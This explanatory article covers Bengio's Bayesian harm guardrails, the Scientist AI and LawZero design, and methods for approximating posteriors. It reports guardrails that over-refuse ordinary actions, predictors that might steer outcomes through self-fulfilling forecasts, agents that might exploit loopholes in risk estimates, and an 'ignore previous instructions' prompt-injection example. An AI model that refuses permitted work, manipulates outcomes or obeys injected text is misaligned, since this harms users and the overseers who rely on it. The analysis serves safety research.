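Whether a very small $\alpha$ is practical depends on whether evidence can distinguish the theories. Suppose T1 is true and the engineers want to remove T2 from the set. With the 1% cut-off, three falls in a row were enough. With $\alpha = 4.8 \times 10^{-8}$, they need about 19 trials on average, and with the cut-off for a 1,000-bit theory, about 870. The number of trials grows only in proportion to the length of the description, because each trial multiplies the odds. A very small $\alpha$ is therefore practical for questions that can be tested on a rig.

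A false alarm can block an action permanently if no safe test can rule it out. Like the pessimistic agent's twin world, a theory can match the true one on everything the plant has done and use $k$ extra bits to add that opening the valve while the plant runs hot will burst the pipe. Its weight then stays at $2^{-k}$ times that of the true theory. Once the true theory has nearly all the remaining weight, the cut-off of $4.8 \times 10^{-8}$ admits every such theory with $k$ up to 24, which is three characters of text. An alarming claim will usually take more than three characters to state, but the true theory will also take more than 20 bits, and the longer it is, the longer the false alarms that get admitted.

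### Ten arms that can explode

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and receives a random reward. Their bandit has ten arms, each with ten yes-or-no features that the agent can see. A hidden vector of ten zeros and ones determines which features are rewarded. An arm's average reward is the number of rewarded features it has, and each reward varies around that average with a standard deviation of 1. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible vectors, and the agent starts with equal weight on each.

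If a reward exceeds a set threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The team set the threshold at about 4.1, the average reward expected from the best of the ten arms. The agent favours arms with higher expected rewards, which are also the most dangerous ones. Each episode lasts at most 25 steps. At each step the guardrail removes the arms whose estimated danger is too high, and if it removes all ten, the episode ends.

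The team ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail at several values of the threshold $C$. The comparison included a "cheating" guardrail with access to the hidden vector.

| Guardrail | Harm estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Harm under the true vector | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, many at 0.1 |
| Averaging | Posterior predictive | No deaths at low thresholds; at higher ones, frequent deaths and generally less reward than the cheating guardrail |
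| First bound | Harm under the vector with the largest weight × harm | About as cautious as the second bound with α near 0 |
| Second bound, α near 0 | Highest harm in a large set | Refused almost everything, even at higher thresholds; few deaths, little reward |
| Second bound, middling α | Highest harm in a smaller set | Similar to averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Second bound, α near 1 | Harm under the likeliest vector or little more | Rarely refused; frequent deaths |

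The agent's deaths under the cheating guardrail at a threshold of 0.1 show how quickly tolerated risks add up. An agent that took a 0.1 risk at each of 25 steps would die with probability 0.93. Keeping the total risk of death below 5% over the same 25 steps would require a threshold of about 0.002.

The refusals follow almost directly from the set-up. With equal weights at the start, any $\alpha$ up to 1/1,024 keeps all the vectors, including the one in which every feature adds to the reward. Under that vector, an arm with five features has an average reward of 5 and a more than 80% chance of exploding. Averaged over all vectors, that chance is about 15%. At a threshold of 0.1, the guardrail accepts only arms with two features or fewer. In about 57% of episodes no such arm exists, so the guardrail ends the episode before the agent acts. The first bound behaves the same way at this point,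 because when all the weights are equal, the largest product comes from the vector that gives the highest chance of an explosion.

The theorem requires an even smaller $\alpha$. The true vector has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee needs $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. Above 1/1,024 the theorem guarantees nothing, and the middling values that let the agent earn a reasonable reward were presumably well above that. In this experiment, the guardrail stopped nearly everything at the settings the proof covers and was useful at larger values of $\alpha$. Approximation can't explain this, because the team computed the posterior exactly and the true vector was always on the list.

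A second test measured how tight the second bound was. The agent chose arms at random for another 10,000 episodes, with no refusals and no deaths, and the team recorded how often the highest harm estimate in the set exceeded the true harm probability. For larger values of $\alpha$, it did so much more often than the theorem guarantees. But among arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large $\alpha$ usually gave an estimate that was too low. The high overall rate came from safer arms, where overestimating harm does not protect anyone. Evaluations of a guardrail should therefore report its errors on dangerous actions separately.

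### What the theorems leave open

Bengio and colleagues finish with six open problems:

1. Over-caution. None of the bounds limits how far the guardrail overestimates harm. They suggest a mentor, as Cohen and Hutter did.
2. Computing the posterior. Exact calculation is feasible for 1,024 vectors but not for realistic theories, so they propose training a neural network to estimate it.
3. Finding the cautious theory. The guardrail has to search for the most alarming plausible theory each time the agent proposes an action. They expect that finding the set $\mathcal{T}^\alpha$ will be much harder than approximating the posterior alone.
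4. Incomplete theories. A full explanation of all the data would be too large to handle. People considering a risky step imagine a short story about what could go wrong, and bounds that work with such fragments would be more practical.
5. Harm in ordinary language. Someone has to turn a written safety rule into a variable with probabilities.
6. Errors in the estimates. A neural network's estimate of risk will sometimes be wrong, and the agent proposing the actions might learn to find the loopholes.

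Records of harm can also differ from harm itself. The paper addresses this by keeping both interpretations, recorded harm and actual harm, in the set of explanations for as long as the records are accurate.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) makes some theoretical progress on the first problem. It describes a Bayesian agent whose prior includes worlds that may stop at any moment and impose a large penalty. When even the best plan has a sufficiently poor expected value, a mentor takes over from the agent's planner. One theorem shows that this happens rarely, a limit the oracle paper lacked. Another shows that the mentor does take over whenever a sufficiently simple program would pick out the present moment as the one to stop at, which the paper treats as a sign of unknown dangers. However, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the condition for deferring holds, so a practical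 version would need an approximation.

Bengio and colleagues take a simpler approach to the sixth problem in their 2026 design. Developers set a conservative threshold for withholding an answer, to allow for errors in the harm estimates. This also avoids the search for an alarming theory. But the developers then need to know how large the errors could be, which is the sixth problem itself.

Some evidence also comes from language-model agents, though with ordinary predictions instead of a posterior. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested guardrails that use a world model to predict the consequences of an agent's actions. Giving the predictions more influence did not steadily improve safety. Using them to constrain the agent's actions sometimes gave useful protection, but the benefit varied between models and environments, the agents completed fewer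 tasks, and the running costs were much higher.

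## How would Scientist AI build and use such a posterior?

The guardrails in the oracle paper rely on a posterior that is already given. Scientist AI is Bengio's plan for a system that would supply one, for much broader questions than which arms of a bandit might explode. The plan's first version, from February 2025, is a research programme without equations. The second, from July 2026, uses true-or-false sentences in ordinary language and includes formal requirements and a safety theorem.

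### The 2025 design

Bengio and colleagues divided the 2025 system into a world-model, which generates causal theories that explain the data, and an inference machine, which answers questions with probabilities. For the plant, the world-model would generate T1 and T2 in proportion to their posterior weights, and the inference machine would return the weighted forecast of 0.82 for deliberately opening the valve.

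The training objective has a single best solution, so more computing power should bring the answers closer to the right probabilities. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with experiments in which current systems became more prone to deception as developers trained them with more computing power. Each answer would also come with a short explanation, and a person or another AI could ask for a fuller justification of any step.

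### Keeping claims apart from facts

Most of the available data are text, which contains mistakes, lies and attempts to persuade. In the 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues require a step called epistemic contextualization, which sorts every training record into one of two kinds. Factual observations are direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements. Everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a particular source said something at a particular place and date. Such a record is true even if what the source said is false.

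| Raw source | Record used for training | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge log | "The gauge read 5.1 bar at 14:02 on 3 March" | Factual observation |
| Manual | "The maker's 2019 manual states: 'Opening the valve lowers the pressure'" | Communication act |
| Operator's message | "An operator wrote on 3 March: 'Careful with that valve!'" | Communication act |

It is true that the operator wrote the warning, even though the warning itself is neither true nor false. The design treats moral claims the same way. Everyone can agree that a certain person said "torture is wrong", whatever they think about the truth of moral statements. Bengio and colleagues accept that the system is not guaranteed to find the moral truth, if there is one.

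Contextualization might also partly protect against prompt injection, an attack that hides commands in text an AI system reads. If a web page contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the system records only that the page contained them. An attacker could still target the software that does the sorting, or plant misleading text throughout the training data.

Recording a claim as a fact is a much more serious error than recording a fact as a claim. If the software records the manual's sentence as a fact, the posterior gives it probability 1, and no trial on the test rig can ever lower that. The system still learns from a real measurement recorded as somebody's claim, but more slowly. The design therefore treats a record as a communication act unless it clearly belongs among the facts.

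### Giving a probability to something nobody observed

The records show that the manual contains the sentence "Opening the valve lowers the pressure", but not whether the sentence is true. This sentence, X, is a latent variable, meaning that the system has to infer whether it is true because no record settles it.

Two components deal with X. The Predictor is a neural network that estimates probabilities, and the Explainer is a second model that proposes latent statements worth considering. Whenever a record says that someone asserted X, the Explainer has to include X itself among its proposals. The Predictor must then account for the record by way of X. With $m$ for "the manual says X" and $\neg X$ for "X is false",

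$$P(m) = P(m \mid X)\,P(X) + P(m \mid \neg X)\,P(\neg X)$$

Suppose the maker would print the sentence with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false, and the probability of X starts at 0.5. Bayes' rule then raises it to 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. A rig trial shows the pressure falling, which enters as a factual observation and triples the odds, raising the probability to 0.90. The manual and the rig trial provide evidence about the same variable, although nobody gave the system X as a fact.

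How much a report should change the odds depends on the details about its source. Suppose a trade website repeats the manual's sentence. If the website tested the valve independently and is as reliable as the manual, its report should also triple the odds. If it copied the manual, its report should leave the odds unchanged. A system that only counted how often people assert X would treat the two cases alike.

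An ordinary language model learns how likely people are to write a sentence. Scientist AI could estimate that too, if the question were about a communication act, such as "The next manual will state that opening the valve lowers the pressure". To ask about the valve itself, the user would enter "Opening the valve lowers the pressure". The two probabilities can differ widely. For example, a claim copied from one manufacturer's manual to another's might have a 0.95 chance of appearing in the next manual but a 0.6 chance of being true.

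This works only if the plain sentence X keeps its ordinary meaning inside the network. Bengio and colleagues expect that it will, because one fact about the valve can explain manuals, messages and measurements together, and giving X another meaning would require a more complicated account of the same data. That is plausible for claims that somebody has measured, but less convincing where the only evidence is what people say, because "the industry believes X" explains the manuals as well as X does. Bengio and colleagues say these assumptions still need testing. Their proposed tests include asking for the same fact in different words or languages, and comparing the answer to "X" with the answer to "someone said X".

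A related problem in AI safety is eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it has learned, not just what a person would expect to hear. The 2026 design partly addresses this by making the system reason through readable statements, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network could still hold information that never appears in those statements.

### One question from start to finish

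Suppose an operator asks whether the pressure will fall within a minute if someone opens the valve while the pressure is steady. The Scaffold, the code that manages the system, turns this question into a query with a context $x$ (someone opens the valve while the pressure is steady) and a statement $y$ (the pressure falls within a minute). The Predictor returns $Q(y \mid x)$, its estimate of the posterior probability $P_n(y \mid x)$ after $n$ training records. The Predictor keeps no memory of earlier queries.

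It can answer directly, in a single pass through the network. That is fast, but the answer may be inconsistent with the network's answers to related questions. The slower method uses the Explainer:

1. The Explainer proposes a small set of latent statements that bear on the query. Here it proposes only X.
2. The Predictor gives X a probability of 0.90, and the system draws "true" or "false" with that probability.
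3. The Predictor answers the query again with the drawn value as part of the context. It gives 0.9 if X is true and 0.1 if X is false.
4. The system repeats these steps $M$ times and averages the answers.

With $z^{(k)}$ for the statements and truth values in draw $k$, the result is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} Q\big(y \mid x, z^{(k)}\big)$$

X is true in about ninety of a hundred draws, so the average is about 0.82. The Explainer can also propose several statements at once, arranged in a chain or a graph. For a mathematical conjecture, it might propose a proof sketch, since a conjecture is often easier to judge with one. The operator can read the statements as an explanation of the answer.

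The slower method of averaging over latent statements is useful because real networks give inconsistent probabilities. If the Predictor matched the posterior exactly, the rules of probability guarantee that averaging over any set of latent statements would give the same answer as asking directly, so the slower method would be pointless. If a real network's direct answer were 0.70 and the average 0.82, at least one of the probabilities involved would have to be wrong, and training could penalise the mismatch. Agreement would not show that the answer is right, since a network can be consistently wrong.

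Before releasing the answer, the Scaffold checks whether doing so could cause harm. Suppose that without an answer, the operators will leave the valve alone, and the probability of a burst pipe will be 0.001. If they are told "0.82", there is an even chance that they will force the valve open and run the plant hotter, which carries a risk of 0.069. Releasing the answer therefore raises the probability of a burst to 0.035 and multiplies the odds by about 36, an increase of 3.6 in log-odds. A guardrail with a log-odds threshold of 1 would withhold the answer, even though 0.82 is an honest estimate.

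The operators would do better to ask instead how likely the pipe is to burst if they force the valve open and run the plant hotter. The answer would be 0.069. That would probably deter them, so the guardrail would release the answer.

### What changed between the two designs

The 2026 mathematics still includes causal theories, which are programs that specify what causes each statement to be true. But the Predictor gives probabilities for statements without writing out a whole theory, so the system can work with fragments of theories, something the oracle paper had listed as an open problem.

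The part that generates explanations also has less influence in the 2026 design. If the 2025 world-model never produced the pump-fault theory, its average would leave that theory out. In the 2026 design, a statement and its negation together cover every possibility, so the pump fault is included under "X is false". The Predictor still needs a good estimate for that case, and it may not have one if its training included nothing about pump faults.

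The designs also differ in how they handle forecasts that influence what they predict. Suppose someone asks whether the operators will open the valve today, and the operators open it with probability 0.9 if the forecast is above 0.5 and 0.1 otherwise. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested making predictions for an imagined world in which Scientist AI doesn't exist or has no influence. If that gave 0.3, the forecast would be wrong once the operators read it, because they would then open the valve with probability 0.1.

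The 2026 design treats publishing a forecast as an intervention and looks for a value $q$ that stays correct after publication:

$$q = Q\big(y \mid x,\, do(\text{publish } q)\big)$$

Here both 0.1 and 0.9 qualify, so the Scaffold has to choose between them, and its choice affects what the operators do. Bengio and colleagues require it to choose by explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm. People can then at least see the choice, whereas a network trained to make its forecasts come true might make it without anyone noticing.

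### What the accuracy claims assume

The 2026 paper uses "theorem" and "proposition" only for results that follow logically from its definitions and assumptions, and "claim" for conclusions that rest on informal arguments.

The first requirement is a training objective that equals zero only when the Predictor matches the posterior on every query. This rules out the arbitrary tie-breaking of maximum likelihood, but it doesn't ensure that training reaches the minimum. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume that, as training continues, both a margin $\delta_t$ and the share of real-world queries on which the Predictor differs from the posterior by more than $\delta_t$ go to zero.

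From this they prove that unjustified confidence becomes rare. Choose a small number $\rho$. The Predictor fails on a query if

$$Q(y \mid x) < \frac{\rho}{2} \quad \text{while} \quad P_n(y \mid x) > \rho$$

A matching condition applies to probabilities close to one. With $\rho = 0.05$, a Predictor that gives the burst pipe a probability of 0.01 fails, because the posterior gives 0.069. In every failure, the Predictor's probability differs from the posterior's by more than $\rho/2$. Once $\delta_t$ drops below $\rho/2$, the assumption covers all such gaps, so the share of queries with a failure goes to zero.

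The proof is correct, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption. The result also concerns the share of queries on which the Predictor fails, and dangerous queries may be a small part of the total. If one query in 10,000 concerns a burst pipe, the Predictor could be overconfident about every such query and still fail on only 0.01% of queries. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that rare failures can remain after any finite amount of training. They compare these failures to the way well-established scientific theories break down when tested under new conditions.

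If engineers know how large the Predictor's errors can be, they can tighten the guardrail to allow for them. For example, with a harm limit of 0.05 and errors of at most 0.02, the guardrail should accept only estimates below 0.03. Finding such an error bound for a real network is a question about finite compute.

Answers that matched the posterior perfectly could still be false. For the posterior to lead to the truth, the design requires at least one correct causal model among the candidates, data that become more informative as they accumulate, and causal mechanisms that stay the same over time. Bengio and colleagues defend the first requirement by noting that programs of unlimited length can express every known scientific model. A correct model is therefore likely to be among the candidates, but its prior could be extremely small.

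### Training without a stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues also want to prevent the Predictor from developing its own goals. Suppose engineers install two versions at the plant and keep the one whose forecasts come true more often. A version could win if its forecasts led the operators to act in ways that made them come true. After enough rounds of selection, the engineers might unintentionally end up with a system that uses its forecasts to steer the plant.

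The 2026 design forbids selection of this kind. The training objective, the network updates and the choice of which version to keep must not depend on the effects of deploying the answers. Engineers may add observed effects to a larger dataset and train a new Predictor on it, but they may not use those effects to reward the current one. The Predictor still learns to forecast the effects of its answers, because the guardrail needs those forecasts.

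The formal version of this rule is called consequence-invariance. If two possible futures are equally probable beforehand and follow from the same past, swapping their labels throughout should change nothing about training except the labels. Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior has the corresponding property, and argue informally that any training objective that rewards preferred futures would violate the rule.

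The paper's main example is a number that moves up or down by one at each step, where publishing a forecast changes the odds of the next move. A consequence-invariant Predictor can't pull the number towards +5 from both sides, because swapping up and down would turn that into a pull towards −5. But a pull towards zero stays the same after the swap, so consequence invariance doesn't rule it out. The amount of protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries a situation has, which the paper does not analyse.

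### How likely is a dangerous Predictor?

Even if training doesn't reward harmful effects, it could produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. In the 2026 design, a Predictor is dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a fixed limit, compared with never answering. The theorem groups Predictors into bands according to their training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. It uses two quantities:

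- $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the networks have random starting weights.
- $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band.

At every step of training,

$$P(\text{the Predictor is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

If one random network in a billion is dangerous in the worst band, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous network is at most one in a million. If training could multiply the share by a billion, the bound would be 1, which is useless because every probability is at most 1. The bound holds because the dangerous share in each band after training is at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$, and the overall probability is an average of these shares, so it can't exceed the largest one.

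The inequality is proved, but the claim that both factors are small rests on argument. Consequence-invariance gives a reason to expect a small $C_{\text{bad}}$, since no training signal favours dangerous Predictors. To argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, Bengio and colleagues consider a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Causing severe harm to 100 users might require the guardrail to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in $10^{20000}$ would make all 10,000 errors.

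The paper presents this number as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the calculation depends entirely on the errors being independent. A single blind spot, such as failing to recognise slow manipulation, could cause all 10,000 errors at once. If one Predictor in a hundred had that blind spot, the dangerous share would be at least one in a hundred. An appendix acknowledges that the argument weakens if dangerous errors have little effect on the training loss.

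Another difficulty is that the guardrail compares the log-odds of harm if the system acts with the log-odds if it abstains. For an untrained network that answers 0.5 to everything, the difference is zero, so the guardrail lets every action through. Bengio and colleagues suggest that starting with probabilities near one half makes dangerous errors less likely, but that would be right if the guardrail required the harm probability itself to be low. If the guardrail has to check a chatbot that already manipulates its users, an untrained Predictor of this kind is dangerous even without coordinated errors. Such networks may be common at the start of training, and $R_{\text{shell}}$ is set by the worst band, so it could be close to one. Adding a fixed limit on the harm probability would fix this.

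The argument applies only to harms that require many coordinated errors, such as a system gradually escaping human oversight. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, interactions between several Predictors, or harm from a single honest mistake, such as a burst pipe caused by an error about a valve. The paper also measures danger using the posterior's own probabilities, so the bound can't reveal a hazard that the posterior underestimates. A limit on each answer also doesn't ensure that a long series of answers is safe, so engineers have to check that separately or assume it.

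### What LawZero has built so far

Most work on Scientist AI now takes place at LawZero, a Montreal non-profit. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, LawZero started inside Mila, the Quebec AI institute Bengio also founded, and he launched it in June 2025. The Logic reported an initial US$30 million from donors. LawZero (2025) then announced a Gates Foundation grant for safety benchmarks and algorithms.

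Much larger sums followed in September 2026, when Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million. LawZero (2026) plans to spend the money on researchers, an office in Berlin and its own computing infrastructure in Canada. The Polish broadcaster TVN24, in *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*, reported C$150 million from Canada and €100 million from Germany, which it converted to more than C$160 million. Those shares add up to slightly more than the announced maximum. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026) confirms that both countries announced investments but doesn't give amounts.

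Scientist AI is still in development. In July 2026, NVIDIA donated computing resources that LawZero (2026) said would be essential for "training and evaluating core components" at scale. The design paper from the same month presents requirements and arguments but reports no measured results for a trained Predictor. It specifies what contextualization should achieve but gives no algorithm for it, and leaves testing its assumptions to future work.

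LawZero also can't build the Predictor by converting an existing language model, because the design calls for training only on contextualized data and such a model has already learned to imitate ordinary text. Bengio and colleagues still suggest fine-tuning one to test whether their training objective makes it safer or more accurate.

They argue that a Predictor trained from scratch need not be less capable than a language model. For any unfinished text, one can write a statement that the next word is "valve", another that it is "pump", and so on. A Predictor with accurate probabilities for all these statements could predict text as well as a language model. They claim this would take no more data or computing power than training a language model, but nobody has yet shown that current training methods can do it.

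## Why can the exact posterior not be computed, and what replaces it?

The Predictor in Bengio's 2026 design has to match a posterior that nobody can calculate for questions of realistic size. With three theories about a valve, Bayes' rule takes three multiplications and one sum. For larger questions, there may be too many theories to list, and the denominator in Bayes' rule is a sum over all of them. Even a single theory's likelihood can be hard to calculate if it involves things nobody recorded. Approximate methods replace the exact weights with a sample of theories or a trained network. The best of these methods come very close to the exact posterior on problems small enough to check.

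### Three separate costs

The first cost is the number of theories. Two variables, the valve and the pressure, allow only three causal graphs without loops: an arrow from valve to pressure (T1), an arrow from pressure to valve (T2), and no arrow (T3). The number $a_n$ of such graphs on $n$ variables follows a known recurrence, starting from $a_0 = 1$:

$$a_n = \sum_{k=1}^{n} (-1)^{k+1} \binom{n}{k}\, 2^{k(n-k)}\, a_{n-k}$$

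Each term counts graphs in which $k$ chosen variables have no incoming arrows and each of them may or may not point to each of the remaining variables. The alternating signs correct for graphs counted more than once. For three variables, the sum is 36 − 12 + 1 = 25.

| Variables | Causal graphs | Time to score them all at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | under a microsecond |
| 4 | 543 | under a microsecond |
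| 5 | 29,281 | about 30 microseconds |
| 10 | about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | about 130 years |

The number of theories that can be written as computer programs has no upper limit. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) works with an infinite list of programs, for which neither the posterior nor any sum over it can be computed exactly.

The second difficulty is computing the denominator of Bayes' rule, which is the sum of every theory's score, where a score is the prior times the likelihood. Comparing T1 with T2 takes only their two scores, but T1's posterior weight depends on the scores of all the other theories. With a score of 0.009, T1 has a weight of 90% if the other scores add up to 0.001, and below 1% if they add up to 1. A theory that nobody has scored can therefore change the weight of every other theory.

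The third cost is the likelihood of a theory with unstated variables. If a pump fault $z$ causes both the valve's position $x$ and the pressure $y$, but the logs don't record faults, the probability of one minute's record is a sum over both possibilities:

$$P(x, y \mid \tau) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid \tau)\,P(x \mid z, \tau)\,P(y \mid z, \tau)$$

A sum of two terms is easy to compute, but 20 hidden yes-or-no conditions that affect one another can require over a million terms for each minute. If the conditions also persist from one minute to the next, we can no longer compute each minute's sum separately and must sum over every possible history of the conditions.

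Unknown numbers cause the same problem. Suppose T1 doesn't specify how often the pressure falls after the valve opens, and every rate $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand. If the pressure fell after eight of ten openings, the likelihood is the average over all these rates, $\int_0^1 \theta^8 (1-\theta)^2\, d\theta = 1/495$. This integral has an exact solution, but most don't. Deleu, Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues (2023) point out in *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* that efficient formulas exist only for limited classes of models, such as linear Gaussian models, in which every effect is a weighted sum of its causes plus bell-shaped noise.

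### A random walk that gets stuck

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids the denominator by walking at random from theory to theory. In the standard version for causal graphs, each step proposes adding or removing one arrow. If the new graph $G'$ scores at least as high as the current graph $G$, the program moves to it. Otherwise it moves with probability

$$\frac{P(G')\,P(D \mid G')}{P(G)\,P(D \mid G)}$$

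The denominator cancels out of this ratio. In the long run, the program spends time at each graph in proportion to its posterior weight.

The long run can take thousands of steps. Suppose the program picks one of the two possible arrows between valve and pressure at random, then proposes removing it if it is there or adding it if it isn't (unless that would create a loop). It can only get from T1 to T2 through T3, which scores 1,800 times lower than T1. It leaves T1 about once in 3,600 steps and goes straight back half the time, so reaching T2 takes about 7,200 steps on average. A run of 1,000 steps that starts at T1 has an 87% chance of never visiting T2, in which case the program would report T1 as practically certain.

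More data makes this worse. With twice as many logs of the same kind, T3 becomes far less likely and the average rises to about 14 million steps, although T1 and T2 keep their weights of 0.90 and 0.10.

A programmer who knew about T2 could add a move that reverses an arrow, and the walk would then cross easily. But in larger problems, two plausible graphs may differ in many arrows, and nobody knows in advance which combined move would connect them. *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) describes several attempts to help the walk move more freely. One is to walk through orderings of the variables instead of graphs, which speeds up the walk but biases the result.

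### A simple distribution that drops an explanation

Variational inference turns the problem into one of fitting. It starts with a family of distributions that are easy to calculate, and adjusts a member $q$ of that family until it is as close as possible to the posterior $p$. There are two common ways to measure the distance:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_\tau q(\tau) \ln \frac{q(\tau)}{p(\tau)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_\tau p(\tau) \ln \frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}$$

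The first, called exclusive, becomes infinite if $q$ gives any weight to a theory whose posterior probability is zero. The second, called inclusive, becomes infinite if $q$ gives no weight to a theory whose posterior probability is positive.

Suppose each $q$ in the family includes the two possible arrows independently, each with its own fixed probability. No member of this family matches the posterior, because T1 and T2 exclude each other. The two measures then lead to very different approximations.

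| | T1 | T2 | T3 | Both arrows (an impossible loop) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Best fit, exclusive | 0.9994 | 0 | 0.0006 | 0 |
| Best fit, inclusive | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The exclusive measure rules out any approximation that gives a loop nonzero probability, so one of the arrows must be dropped. Dropping T2 adds a penalty of only about 0.15 bits. This happens because the family can't represent the right answer. Under the same measure, a learner that could divide its weight freely between explanations A and B had no reason to drop either. With the inclusive measure, the approximation keeps T2, but at a tenth of its proper weight, and gives 9% probability to a graph that cannot exist.

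Most variational methods use the exclusive measure because they can estimate it from samples of $q$. The inclusive measure is an average over samples from the posterior, which the method is supposed to provide.

Deleu, Góis and colleagues found a similar loss of alternatives in real data. They compared seven methods on 853 measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells. BCD Nets, a variational method, returned only two different graphs in 1,000 samples. DiBS, another variational method, makes loops less likely but doesn't rule them out, and 1.5% of its graphs contained one.

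BCD Nets nevertheless came closest to the reference graph from earlier research, needing about 18 changes to arrows on average, compared with 21 to 23 for the other methods. It did so by proposing only about four arrows per graph, where the reference has 17. Closeness to a single accepted graph is therefore a poor test of a posterior. None of the seven methods ranked the reference graph's arrows much better than chance, with scores from 0.48 to 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The reference may itself be incomplete.

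### Weighted guesses

Another approach is to guess theories and then correct for how they were guessed. Importance weighting draws theories from a proposal distribution $g$, gives each a weight of $P(\tau)\,P(D \mid \tau)/g(\tau)$, and rescales the weights to add up to one. The number of draws needed for a given accuracy can grow in proportion to

$$\sum_\tau \frac{p(\tau)^2}{g(\tau)}$$

where $p$ is again the posterior. Suppose half the posterior weight lies on the pump-fault theory, but the proposal produces that theory only once in 10,000 draws. The sum is then at least $0.5^2/0.0001 = 2{,}500$, so the method could need about 2,500 times as many draws as sampling directly from the posterior. In 1,000 draws, there is a 90% chance that the pump fault never appears. The other weights would still add up to one, so they would give no sign that half the posterior was missing.

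Sequential Monte Carlo spreads the guessing over several rounds. In each round, the program weights a population of theories, copies those with large weights, discards most of those with small ones, and alters some of the survivors. To decide when to copy and discard, it calculates the effective sample size, $1/\sum_i w_i^2$. Four theories with weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an effective sample size of only 1.06. If the alterations never produce the pump-fault theory, extra rounds only add variations on the survivors.

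### Building a graph one arrow at a time

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to build theories from scratch, producing each with probability proportional to its score. The thesis *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) observes that causal graphs suit this method well because they consist of separate arrows.

In the 2022 version, each state is a graph without loops, and the starting state has no arrows. At each state, a neural network assigns probabilities to the available actions, which are adding a missing arrow that would not create a loop, or stopping and returning the current graph. A graph's score is its prior times its likelihood, $R(G) = P(G)\,P(D \mid G)$.

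Training tries to make the network satisfy a balance condition for every pair of graphs $G$ and $G'$ that differ by one added arrow:

$$R(G')\,P_B(G \mid G')\,P_\theta(\text{stop} \mid G) = R(G)\,P_\theta(G' \mid G)\,P_\theta(\text{stop} \mid G')$$

$P_\theta$ gives the network's probabilities. $P_B$ is a fixed backward rule that removes one of the arrows in $G'$ at random, so if $G'$ has $k$ arrows, $P_B$ is $1/k$. The loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides.

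Suppose the plant now logs pump faults, and the engineers consider only two possible arrows, from the fault $Z$ to the valve $X$ and from $Z$ to the pressure $Y$. This leaves four graphs. Let their scores be 1, 2, 3 and 14, after multiplying all of them by the same constant, which changes no ratio. A perfectly trained network would have these probabilities:

| Graph so far | Score | Stop | Add Z → X | Add Z → Y |
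|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrows | 1 | 1/20 | 9/20 | 10/20 |
| Z → X | 2 | 2/9 | – | 7/9 |
| Z → Y | 3 | 3/10 | 7/10 | – |
| Both | 14 | 1 | – | – |

The network can build the graph with both arrows in two orders. Adding Z → X first has probability 9/20 × 7/9 = 0.35, and adding Z → Y first has probability 10/20 × 7/10 = 0.35. The total is 0.70, which equals the graph's share of the total score, 14/20. The balance condition also holds. For the step from the graph with only Z → X to the graph with both arrows, the left side is 14 × 1/2 × 2/9 and the right side is 2 × 7/9 × 1, and both equal 14/9.

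To see why this works in general, define the flow through a graph as $F(G) = R(G)/P_\theta(\text{stop} \mid G)$. The balance condition then becomes

$$F(G')\,P_B(G \mid G') = F(G)\,P_\theta(G' \mid G)$$

Now add up both sides over every graph $G$ that could come just before $G'$. The backward probabilities add up to one, so the flow through $G'$ equals the total flow arriving from its predecessors. Starting from the empty graph $G_0$ and adding one arrow at a time, it follows that the network visits each graph $G$ with probability $F(G)/F(G_0)$. The probability that it stops there is

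$$\frac{F(G)}{F(G_0)} \times P_\theta(\text{stop} \mid G) = \frac{R(G)}{F(G_0)}$$

If the loss is zero for every pair, the network samples each graph with probability proportional to its score, so its samples are exact draws from the posterior. The constant $F(G_0)$ must then equal the sum of all the scores, which is the denominator of Bayes' rule, and training finds it without adding up the scores directly. In the example, it is $1 \div (1/20) = 20$.

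Training needs only the ratio of scores between neighbouring graphs. With the usual priors and likelihoods, adding an arrow into the pressure changes only how well the graph accounts for the pressure, so updating the ratio takes little computation. Each sample also starts from the empty graph, so the network doesn't have to pass through T3 to get from T1 to T2.

It still has to discover both during training. There are far too many pairs to check them all, so Deleu, Góis and colleagues trained on steps the network had taken, plus some random ones to encourage exploration. If the network never builds graphs of a certain kind, training doesn't correct it on those graphs, however small its measured loss is on others.

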